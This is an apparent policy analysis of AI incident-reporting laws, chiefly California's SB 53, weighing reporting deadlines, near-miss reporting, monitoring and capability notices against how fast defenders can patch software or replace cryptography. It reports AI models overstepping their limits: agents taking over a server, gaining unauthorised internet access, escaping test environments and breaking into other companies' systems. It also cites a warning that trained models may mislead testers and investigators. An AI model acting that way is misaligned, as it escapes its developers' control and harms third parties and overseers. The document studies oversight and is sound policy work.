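Legislators may have chosen events because events are easier to date than capabilities. A capability can appear gradually, and a test result depends on how hard the testers try. Mythos Preview got further with more tokens, and the version AISI tested in May finished The Last Ones twice as often as the April version. A deadline that ran from the day a model became able to attack a corporate network would need a fixed test, a pass mark and a token budget. Without these, a developer could argue for almost any starting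 date.

The public announcement in April gave defenders 143 days before the release of GLM-5.3's weights. They would have lost most of that time by waiting for an incident. If SB 53 had covered the break-in by Mythos 5, a related model, Anthropic's report would have been due on 8 August, 20 days before the release. A 72-hour deadline would have left 32 days.

### Whether voluntary warnings make a legal duty unnecessary

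A statutory incident report on Mythos Preview would have added almost nothing. Anthropic warned the public on the first day, the British government published its own results within a week, and selected defenders could use the model. Cal OES would have had no duty to pass on a report filed on the first day. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the results were public by early May. Opponents of further reporting duties can fairly say that the voluntary system worked faster than any deadline in the incident laws.

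But the developer controlled most of that system. Anthropic chose when to announce the model, who got access and how much to disclose. Outsiders do not know how long the company had known about the capability before 7 April. AISI could test the model early only because Anthropic agreed.

Z.ai published no hacking benchmark results for GLM-5.2 in June, according to CAISI, although the model was probably better at hacking than any other open-weight model at the time. Two months later, it published such results for GLM-5.3 and issued a warning. Because of what Z.ai chose to publish, a defender relying on developers' announcements would have received a clear signal about GLM-5.3 but not about GLM-5.2.

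The public learned what OpenAI's unreleased prototype could do only after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had no release planned, so there was no launch at which it would naturally have described the prototype's abilities.

A developer may also have reasons to stay silent. Announcing an unprecedented hacking ability can attract customers and show that a company takes safety seriously, but it can also bring demands to restrict the model. The same company might weigh these effects differently a year later if it is short of money or has fallen behind a rival.

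The next developer may have to disclose a capability before anyone is hurt, in the risk summaries that SB 53 requires or the model reports under the EU's code. These disclosure rules do not require developers to give government testers early access or defenders a head start, and most of the open-weight developers that caught up appear to fall outside the American rules.

The federal government's arrangements had similar gaps. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risk but does not cover open-weight ones. Officials could still test Kimi K3 before its weights came out because Moonshot had made the model available eleven days earlier. If Moonshot had published the weights on the first day, as open-weight developers often do, the government's assessment would have come a week too late to give advance warning.

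## How long defences take to put in place

Some defences against a new AI capability take days, others take months, and replacing the cryptography that protects the internet takes years. Withdrawing an algorithm that nobody uses yet takes less time than almost any estimate of the open-weight lag. Software repairs can be finished within the lag if it is long or the incident is discovered quickly. The official timetable for replacing cryptography is longer than any of the estimates.

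The table shows the longest that a defence can take (N in the earlier formula) and still be ready in time, for lags of four, seven and ten months. The third column subtracts a 15-day reporting deadline, and the fourth also subtracts a two-month (61-day) detection delay. This detection delay is shorter than all three measured at Anthropic but far longer than the nine days OpenAI needed to connect its models to the Hugging Face intrusion.

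| Lag | Days | After a 15-day report | After a two-month detection delay as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 122 | 107 | 46 |
| 7 months | 213 | 198 | 137 |
| 10 months | 304 | 289 | 228 |

These figures assume that the incident happens on the day the closed model is released and that the recipient of the report warns defenders the same day.

### Withdrawing HAWK before anyone used it

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to check that a message or website comes from its supposed source. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it was one of nine candidates left in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview found in about 60 hours. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.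 The designers withdrew HAWK the day after publication, according to their website, *Hawk*.

The attack reduced the expected work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break but were much weaker than their designers had thought. Doubling the scheme's parameters would have restored the lost security but made keys and signatures longer. A signature is 555 bytes in HAWK-512 and 1,221 bytes in HAWK-1024. The designers concluded that such simple repairs would make HAWK uncompetitive with other schemes.

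The defence took longer than one day, because Anthropic had shown the designers the attack in June, between 29 and 58 days before they withdrew the scheme. They may have decided early and waited for the publication date they had agreed with Anthropic, so N could have been from a few days to about two months.

The withdrawal was simple because HAWK was not in use, so nobody had to change any software. It had entered the third round of the competition only on 14 May, and NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* says that round is expected to last about two years. If Mythos Preview had found the same flaw after NIST adopted HAWK and companies built it into their products, all of those products would have needed a replacement for it.

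The attack on HAWK was also easy to verify. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that when an attack runs from start to finish in a few hours, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key.

Anthropic's second result was much harder to check. Mythos Preview found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack has no practical effect on the full cipher. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was correct. If defenders had to spend a month checking a warning before acting on it, the check alone would take up 28% of the 107 days in the table, or 66% of the 46 days.

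### Repairing software

To fix a software flaw, the maker has to write and release a patch, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. By custom, someone who finds a critical flaw reports it to the maker privately and waits up to 90 days for a patch before making the flaw public, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

The custom of waiting 90 days before disclosing a flaw assumes that nobody else is likely to have found it. The security expert Himanshu Anand argues that this no longer holds, since language models find flaws faster. If two people can find the same flaw with the same model in the same week, keeping it secret for 90 days may protect an attacker more than it protects users.

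Patches can be slow to install even when they are ready. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that security teams often have to test that a patch will not crash their systems, and that many patches require downtime. A hospital, for example, cannot take its patient records offline whenever a supplier releases an update. Most cyberattacks target known flaws that the victim has not yet patched.

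A new AI capability also creates far more work than a single flaw does. Software makers would together have needed to complete about 70 repairs a day to deal with the more than 10,000 findings from Project Glasswing before GLM-5.3's weights were due. Anthropic says people already struggle to sort, check and repair all the bugs language models find.

#### Epoch AI's Firefox study

Epoch AI's Firefox experiment exploited the patch gap, the time between when a fix's code is published and when the update containing it is released. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions tested, released between 17 September and 26 October. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

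The researchers imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources and used only information that was public when each version came out. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours. None of the companies that hosted the model for them, including Z.ai, refused or blocked the work.

The cost of about $1,000 per attack excludes setup. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment. A criminal might not need all that preparation, but the first attack would probably cost well over $1,000.

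The researchers spent about another $100,000 trying the same approach on Google Chrome, but it failed. They do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Five days after the article came out, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the researchers had named as a possible stronger model.

The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on an unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder.

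Mythos Preview, a closed model, had shown a similar ability months earlier. Anthropic gave it 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from eight of them. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. GLM-5.3 succeeded with all six Firefox versions, but it only had to read a file, whereas Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits had to run code of the attacker's choosing. The results therefore don't show that GLM-5.3 is the better model.

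Axios reported the Mythos Preview results on 8 June, so software makers had public notice that the patch gap was becoming more dangerous 81 days before GLM-5.3's weights were due. They can shorten the gap by changing their release schedules, which can be much faster than repairing thousands of flaws. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough, since GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

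An open-weight model can already exploit the patch gap, which used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a leading closed model. Every published fix for Firefox may now give attackers a new opportunity within a day or two. A user who installs updates a month late could be exposed for about four weeks each time, however early anyone warned of the capability.

### Replacing cryptography that is already in use

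On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, with help from unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They explain that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming error would not remove them. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public.

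The defence is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of algorithms that NIST has standardised. They were designed to resist quantum computers, but they also help here because they rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

The two companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, before the public knew of them, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency told operators of National Security Systems, the government's most sensitive networks, to speed up their move immediately, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026). The companies explained their part in the discovery three days later. They are withholding the exact dates on which they found the weaknesses, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the government knew before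 the public did.

The companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now. Their new target is the first half of 2027, with critical systems finished earlier. That gives them at most 207 days from the joint statement to 30 June. The work may take longer than that in total, because they could have started as soon as they found the weaknesses.

Most organisations will probably need more time. According to AiSeek's *Anthropic and OpenAI Move AI Safeguard Migration* (2026), American and British cybersecurity authorities have set the start of 2031 as the goal for the upgrade, 1,488 days (about 49 months) after the joint statement. AI companies employ many engineers and control much of their own software, whereas a hospital or water company may have to wait until the makers of its equipment support the new algorithms.

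In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, promised to help with the transition. They supported the government's call to move "as soon as possible" but did not set a date. If they update the cloud services, browsers and phones that others rely on, many of their customers will have less to do themselves.

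A defence that takes four years to put in place has to remain a good choice throughout. In December Claude found a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that the attack is far from practical and that the standards remain secure. The attack is also unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement. But organisations partway through a long migration may face more results like this, and each one will need checking.

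Moving to new algorithms does not protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as signatures, someone could store encrypted traffic now and read it once an attack becomes available. Defences for information that must stay secret for decades may therefore come too late even if they are in place before open-weight models catch up.

### Which defences fit within the lag

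The next table shows the time available minus the time each defence takes, in days. The first number in each cell allows for a 15-day report, and the second also allows for a two-month detection delay. A negative number means the defence would be late.

| Defence | Time needed | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing HAWK (longest estimate) | 58 days | 49 / −12 | 140 / 79 | 231 / 170 |
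| Releasing a software patch within the customary limit | 90 days | 17 / −44 | 108 / 47 | 199 / 138 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own migration | 207 days | −100 / −161 | −9 / −70 | 82 / 21 |
| Official migration goal | 1,488 days | −1,381 / −1,442 | −1,290 / −1,351 | −1,199 / −1,260 |

HAWK can be withdrawn in time in every case but one, and even in that case, the shortest estimate of 29 days would leave 17 days to spare.

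For software, the numbers are the time users would have to install the patch after its release. An organisation that installs patches once a month would be protected in time if the lag was seven months, even with slow detection. If the lag was four months, it might miss the date by up to two weeks, even if the developer discovered the incident at once. If the maker released the patch in 30 days instead of 90, users would have 60 more days. With a four-month lag, that would make the monthly schedule safe if detection was fast, but users would still have only 16 days if it was slow.

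The four- and seven-month columns matter most for patching, because they are the two ends of AISI's range for hacking.

In the seven-month case with immediate detection, Anthropic's and OpenAI's migration finishes nine days late, so small changes in the assumptions would alter the result. Reporting within 72 hours would save 12 days, and the migration would finish three days early. The companies also found the weaknesses with unreleased models. If they found them at least nine days before a comparable closed model was released, the migration would be on time without a shorter reporting deadline.

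Even with a ten-month lag, the official goal is more than three years too late, so neither instant reporting nor perfect detection would be enough to meet the deadline. Defences this slow have to begin before anyone knows which model will make them necessary. Some had already begun. NIST had set the replacement standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI planned to adopt them.

These comparisons are less certain for cryptography than for software, because the lags come from tests of hacking and general ability. An open-weight model could match a closed one at attacking software and still be far behind in mathematical research, which would give defenders more time. Anthropic has worked with three universities on CryptanalysisBench, which tests how well models attack ciphers. Running it on open-weight models could show how far they lag in this skill.

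### Who has to be told

A confidential report starts a defence only if it reaches the people who must act, and their number varies widely. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* lists ten people as designers of the HAWK signature scheme. Anthropic could tell those ten in private, and they could withdraw the scheme without anyone else's help. A flaw in one company's software is almost as simple to handle at first, because the company can start work on a patch after a private message. Users need to act only once there is a patch to install.

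Replacing deployed cryptography requires action from nearly everyone who runs a computer system. While the December findings were confidential, the government and the two companies could start work. But a bank or hospital that had not heard of the findings had no new reason to hurry. The state incident-reporting laws could create the same problem, because they do not require officials to warn potential victims.

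The two companies' report to the government also appears to have been voluntary. SB 53 probably would not have required it, because nobody had exploited the mathematical weakness and so it had not harmed anyone.

A published warning reaches defenders and attackers at the same time. Digital Today, citing Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, describes attacks on flaws in two developer tools. The attacks began 20 hours after disclosure for Langflow, which is used to build AI agents, and 9 hours and 41 minutes after disclosure for Marimo. Most organisations cannot test and install a patch that quickly, so the disclosure may at first put them in more danger.

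The risk depends on what the warning contains. Anthropic could publish the whole attack on HAWK, including demonstration code, because HAWK had no users to harm. In December, by contrast, the two companies withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They could still advise people to adopt the post-quantum standards, since that advice does not reveal how to break the old ones.

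But this secrecy makes the warning harder to act on. An organisation that does not know which algorithms are weak cannot replace those first. It also cannot check these findings the way anyone could check the HAWK findings, so it has to trust the companies and the government when deciding whether to pay for a faster migration.

Software makers are less able to rely on secrecy, because a patch can show an attacker where the flaw was. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This stops attackers from studying a fix before release, but anyone can examine the finished update. Mythos Preview's attacks on Windows show that a model can do this without the source code. After release, users' remaining defence is to install the patch before someone turns it into an attack.

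## Proposals to make reports arrive earlier

Several proposals could give defenders far more time than a shorter deadline would. Replacing California's 15-day deadline with New York's 72-hour one would save 12 days, while monitoring that found incidents within a week would have saved more than five months in one of Anthropic's cases.

The table sorts the proposals by the stage each would shorten: the wait for a reportable incident (I), the detection delay (D), the developer's time to report (R) or the recipient's time to pass on a warning (S). The estimates are rough, and most are based on the few 2026 incidents with known dates.

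| Proposal | Shortens | Estimated gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72-hour deadline instead of 15 days | R | 12 days | Less complete first reports |
| Near-miss reporting | I | 15–55 days | Many more reports to read |
| Monitoring during training and tests | D | 2 to at least 175 days | Engineering work, computing power, slower research |
| Prompt warnings from the state | S | About 180 days on average, compared with the yearly summary | Risk of helping attackers |
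| Sharing between developers | D at other companies | 16 days | Rivals learn of each other's failures |
| Notice of a new capability | I and D | 75–123 days | Needs an agreed test |

Adding these gains together would overstate the total. For example, detecting incidents faster would not make notices of a model's new capabilities arrive earlier, because those notices don't depend on an incident.

### Near misses

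A law that covered near misses could produce evidence before anyone was hurt. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. In the hospital study mentioned earlier, incidents that hurt nobody outnumbered harmful ones by about 4.6 to 1. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

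These ratios allow a rough calculation. Suppose harmful incidents happen at random, once every 60 days on average, and near misses happen r times as often. The average wait for the first event of either kind is then:

**60 ÷ (1 + r) days**

With the hospital ratio, the first evidence comes after about 11 days instead of 60. At 300 to 1, it comes within hours. However, the 60 days are invented, and AI may not have the same ratio as medicine. Near misses may also take longer to discover because they have no victim to complain.

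In the OpenAI case, if a wider law had covered the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own server, the reporting deadline could have started running on 5 July, 15 days before OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the law had covered the agents' first unauthorised internet access in May, the deadline could have started running 55 days before OpenAI made that link.

Near-miss systems in other industries tend to be voluntary, and Wei and Heim find general agreement that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator and removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to penalise anyone.

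The same design failed on the railways, where only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined NASA's confidential system for reporting close calls, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers would be hard to recruit too, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models. Some of the aviation programmes also rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

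Compulsory reporting avoids the recruitment problem and can change companies' behaviour even when reports arrive late. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by 10.1%. But a company that fears a fine has a reason to interpret the reporting trigger narrowly. When some states exempted encrypted data from their breach laws, companies did not report thefts that included the encryption key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches.

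According to Wei and Heim, a single system rarely works well for both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because the two purposes call for different rules. For AI, that favours requiring reports of a few clearly defined events and having a separate voluntary channel for other near misses. Illinois's arrangement would be a poor fit for the voluntary channel because its reports go directly to the Attorney General.

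Wei and Heim also suggest requiring reports of severe incidents in two stages, with a brief report soon after discovery and corrections later. This would reduce the main drawback of a 72-hour deadline, which is that early reports may contain mistakes. For example, Anthropic's first account of its break-ins was wrong about their cause, but a short initial report could have described the events without explaining them.

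### OpenAI's proposal for monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI became the first major AI lab to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's definition of such incidents, which covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

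If monitoring had found every such incident within seven days, it would have saved two days in the Hugging Face case, 78 to 107 days for the earliest of the Anthropic break-ins disclosed in July, and at least 175 days for the one in January. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably fall outside OpenAI's definition, because the model only filled in a public form.

The definition would also exclude the clearest early sign in OpenAI's own case, because the server that its agents had taken over by 5 July belonged to OpenAI rather than a third party. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls, but a duty to prevent such events would not require developers to report them.

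Even with monitoring, a developer could discover a harmless break-in on the first day and lawfully tell nobody, unless California also required reports of such incidents. Because the proposal concerns models in training or evaluation, it would also do little to speed up the discovery of criminals who misuse a released model.

OpenAI says its own stronger controls took substantial engineering work and computing power and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such demands could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the protections might be necessary anyway. The compute threshold limits the problem, because few small companies can afford a training run of more than 10^26 operations.

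### California's recommendations and independent oversight

California published broader recommendations on 18 November 2026 in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared them after consulting Cal OES and a group of outside experts. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the recommendations would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. They would also let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

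The Governor's announcement gives no new trigger or deadline, so how much time the expanded reporting would gain is unknown. Independent testing could gain the most time, since it might reveal a dangerous ability before release. The shutdown power would work on a closed model but not on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

These changes need legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. If a new bill followed the same calendar, it would take effect in January 2028, and the wait would be more than three times as long as the four-month lag.

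California has already passed two laws on outside oversight. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. OpenAI supported bills on both subjects, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

Audits are too infrequent to replace monitoring. If incidents are spread evenly through the year and an auditor examines the records annually, the average time between an incident and the audit is about 182 days. The audit would reveal only a third of incidents within a four-month lag and 58% within a seven-month lag. Auditors can be more useful by checking that the developer's own monitoring works.

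Investigators also need records to examine. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. In August, Anthropic could discover its January break-in only because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 90 days, the break-in might never have been discovered. A rule on keeping records would require storage and create some privacy risk, but would not slow research.

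Even complete records can be misleading. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. They say scientists have no reliable way to minimise this problem.

### Passing on warnings faster

If a state warned defenders within three days of receiving a report, they would learn of the incident about 180 days earlier on average than if they waited for California's yearly summary. Officials would have to decide quickly which reports matter. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. One of its writers, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES, and another, Kevin Wei,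 also co-wrote the study of nine industries.

Triage becomes more important if the law covers near misses. Suppose 301 reports arrive together, only one reveals a dangerous new capability, and an office can read five a day. Reading them in random order would delay the important one by about 30 days on average, which would cancel most of the 49 days gained in the hospital example. Staff could avoid most of that delay if they could sort the reports in a day by asking whether each one describes something open-weight models cannot yet do. But they would need technical expertise, and in a hurried sort they could misclassify the important report.

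The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a model for routing reports after they arrive. Wei and Heim describe how it receives many kinds of reports through a single contact point and sends each one to the right agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency for pollution. An AI office could similarly send a report about hacking to the state's cybersecurity center and one about biological weapons to health officials. However, sending a warning to more people makes it more likely to reach attackers.

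Developers could also warn one another. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its records. If OpenAI had told other developers about its compromised server on 5 July, Anthropic might have found its own cases 16 days sooner, assuming a private warning would also have prompted it to search.

Developers have reasons not to share reports with rivals, who could use an account of a failed test to win customers or learn about an unreleased model. Removing the company's name could ease these concerns, but there are so few frontier developers that the others might guess it. A standard format would at least make reports easier to compare.

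### Reporting a capability before any incident

The largest predictable gain comes from requiring a report without waiting for an incident. In the invented example at the start, I was 30 days and D was 45, so a notice on the day of release would arrive 75 days earlier. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 123 days before a report on the later break-in by Mythos 5 would have been due under a 15-day deadline.

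OpenAI gave such a notice voluntarily in August 2026, without waiting for an attack. It said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls.

A proposed California ballot initiative would require companies to notify a new seven-member commission before expanding the capabilities of their AI systems (Attorney General of California, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies*, 2026). Almost every update expands a model's capabilities a little, so the commission could constantly receive notices that contained nothing useful.

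A specific threshold, such as completing a certain simulated attack in three of ten attempts, would avoid this. Legislators or an agency would have to choose the test and update it. They would also have to require developers to run it, because a company that has never tested its model has no result to report. This is one reason to combine capability notices with the independent testing in California's recommendations.

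### The case for keeping the laws narrow

Supporters of SB 53 regard its narrowness as a strength. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, published before the 2026 incidents, argues that the law leaves room for experiment and bases rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Legislators can then use the reports to decide which further rules they need, if any. Brookings similarly describes the aim as building evidence without freezing an economically and scientifically valuable technology.

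On this view, requiring more paperwork can leave officials less informed. The Reason Foundation objects even to SB 53's quarterly risk summaries, which large developers must send whether or not anything has changed. It fears "bureaucratic sludge that buries insights into true risks" unless Cal OES analyses and shares what it learns. If officials receive only a few reports, all about serious events, they are likely to give them careful attention.

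False alarms could be the greater danger. Suppose one report in 300 deserves a public warning, and officials always recognise it but also issue warnings for 5% of the others. They would issue about 15 false alarms for every real warning. A hospital that had cancelled operations because of several false alarms might ignore a real one.

Different rules in each state add to the burden. In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation without improving safety. It has since called for a federal law and supports clear incident-reporting rules for a handful of well-resourced labs, but it opposes applying frontier safety requirements to start-ups and small developers far from the frontier.

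The 2026 incidents weaken the argument that a narrow trigger captures the reports that matter. SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion or, apparently, on any of Anthropic's break-ins. The risk that a model will break into another company without instructions is no longer hypothetical, so reporting it would fit the Reason Foundation's own standard. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calls the narrower coverage a mistake.

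Voluntary disclosure has not reliably filled the gap. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold concludes that voluntary reports are insufficient and wants reporting to be compulsory.

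The number of known cases also suggests that a modest expansion of reporting would be manageable. The Governor of California counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and an office could read that many reports carefully. A law should not require a report for every suspicious log entry, because an office could not carefully read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged. The evidence best supports adding one clearly defined category, unauthorised access by a model to someone else's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt.

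### Whether rules for closed developers matter

Even a perfect reporting law might seem pointless if dangerous open-weight models come from developers it does not cover. Most of the open-weight models that have caught up so far appear to fall below the American compute threshold, and many come from China. California could learn about every incident at OpenAI and still have no power over Z.ai's next release. The burden of reporting would fall on the companies that can monitor customers and withdraw a model.

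The threshold may also become outdated faster than its supporters expect. The Reason Foundation estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, it would take more than four and a half years before an equally capable model could be trained with one eleventh of the computing power. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 after only five months, using about one eleventh of the computing power if Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right.

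Some dangers may appear first in open-weight models. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto, which showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. They consider this more concerning than OpenAI's intrusion. A worm that relied on a closed model would stop working if the developer cut off its access, so incidents at closed developers might give no warning of this threat.

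However, a reporting law can provide early warning about open-weight models even if it doesn't control them. Closed models have usually reached new levels of hacking ability before open-weight ones, so an incident at a closed-model developer can be the earliest real-world evidence of what open-weight models will soon do.

Reporting by closed developers has value even though it cannot stop a capability from spreading, so the objection is only partly right. How much value it has depends on how quickly reports arrive. A report on Anthropic's January break-in, for example, would have come after GLM-5.2 had caught up on narrow hacking tasks. For dangers that depend on open weights, such as the worm, officials need tests of the open-weight models.

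### What open-weight developers could report

Matias and Zhang recommend incident reporting across the whole supply chain because an open-weight developer usually cannot see how people use its model after release. Reports could also come from the companies that host models and those that build products with them, which are often closer to the harm. In a European survey cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency.

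Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories all report harm from pesticides that the manufacturer may never see. Hosting companies and victims could likewise report misuse of open-weight models, and their reports could show which attacks criminals had begun to use and which defences to repair first. These reports would still miss many people who run a model on their own machines, and they would come too late to give defenders time to prepare before the release.

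Before release, an open-weight developer can observe its model as closely as a closed-model developer can, because it controls the tests and keeps the logs. It could therefore report an escape or a dangerous result while it can still delay the weights. If the developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had notified officials on the day they announced the models, officials would have had 11 days before Kimi K3's weights were due and 14 days before GLM-5.3's, enough time to test the model or speed up a patch that was nearly ready.

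Applying California's current 15-day deadline to open-weight developers would not guarantee a report before the weights are released. If Z.ai had discovered an incident on the day it announced GLM-5.3, its report would have been due one day after it released the weights. To guarantee an earlier report, the law would have to require these developers to report before release, however recently they had discovered the incident.
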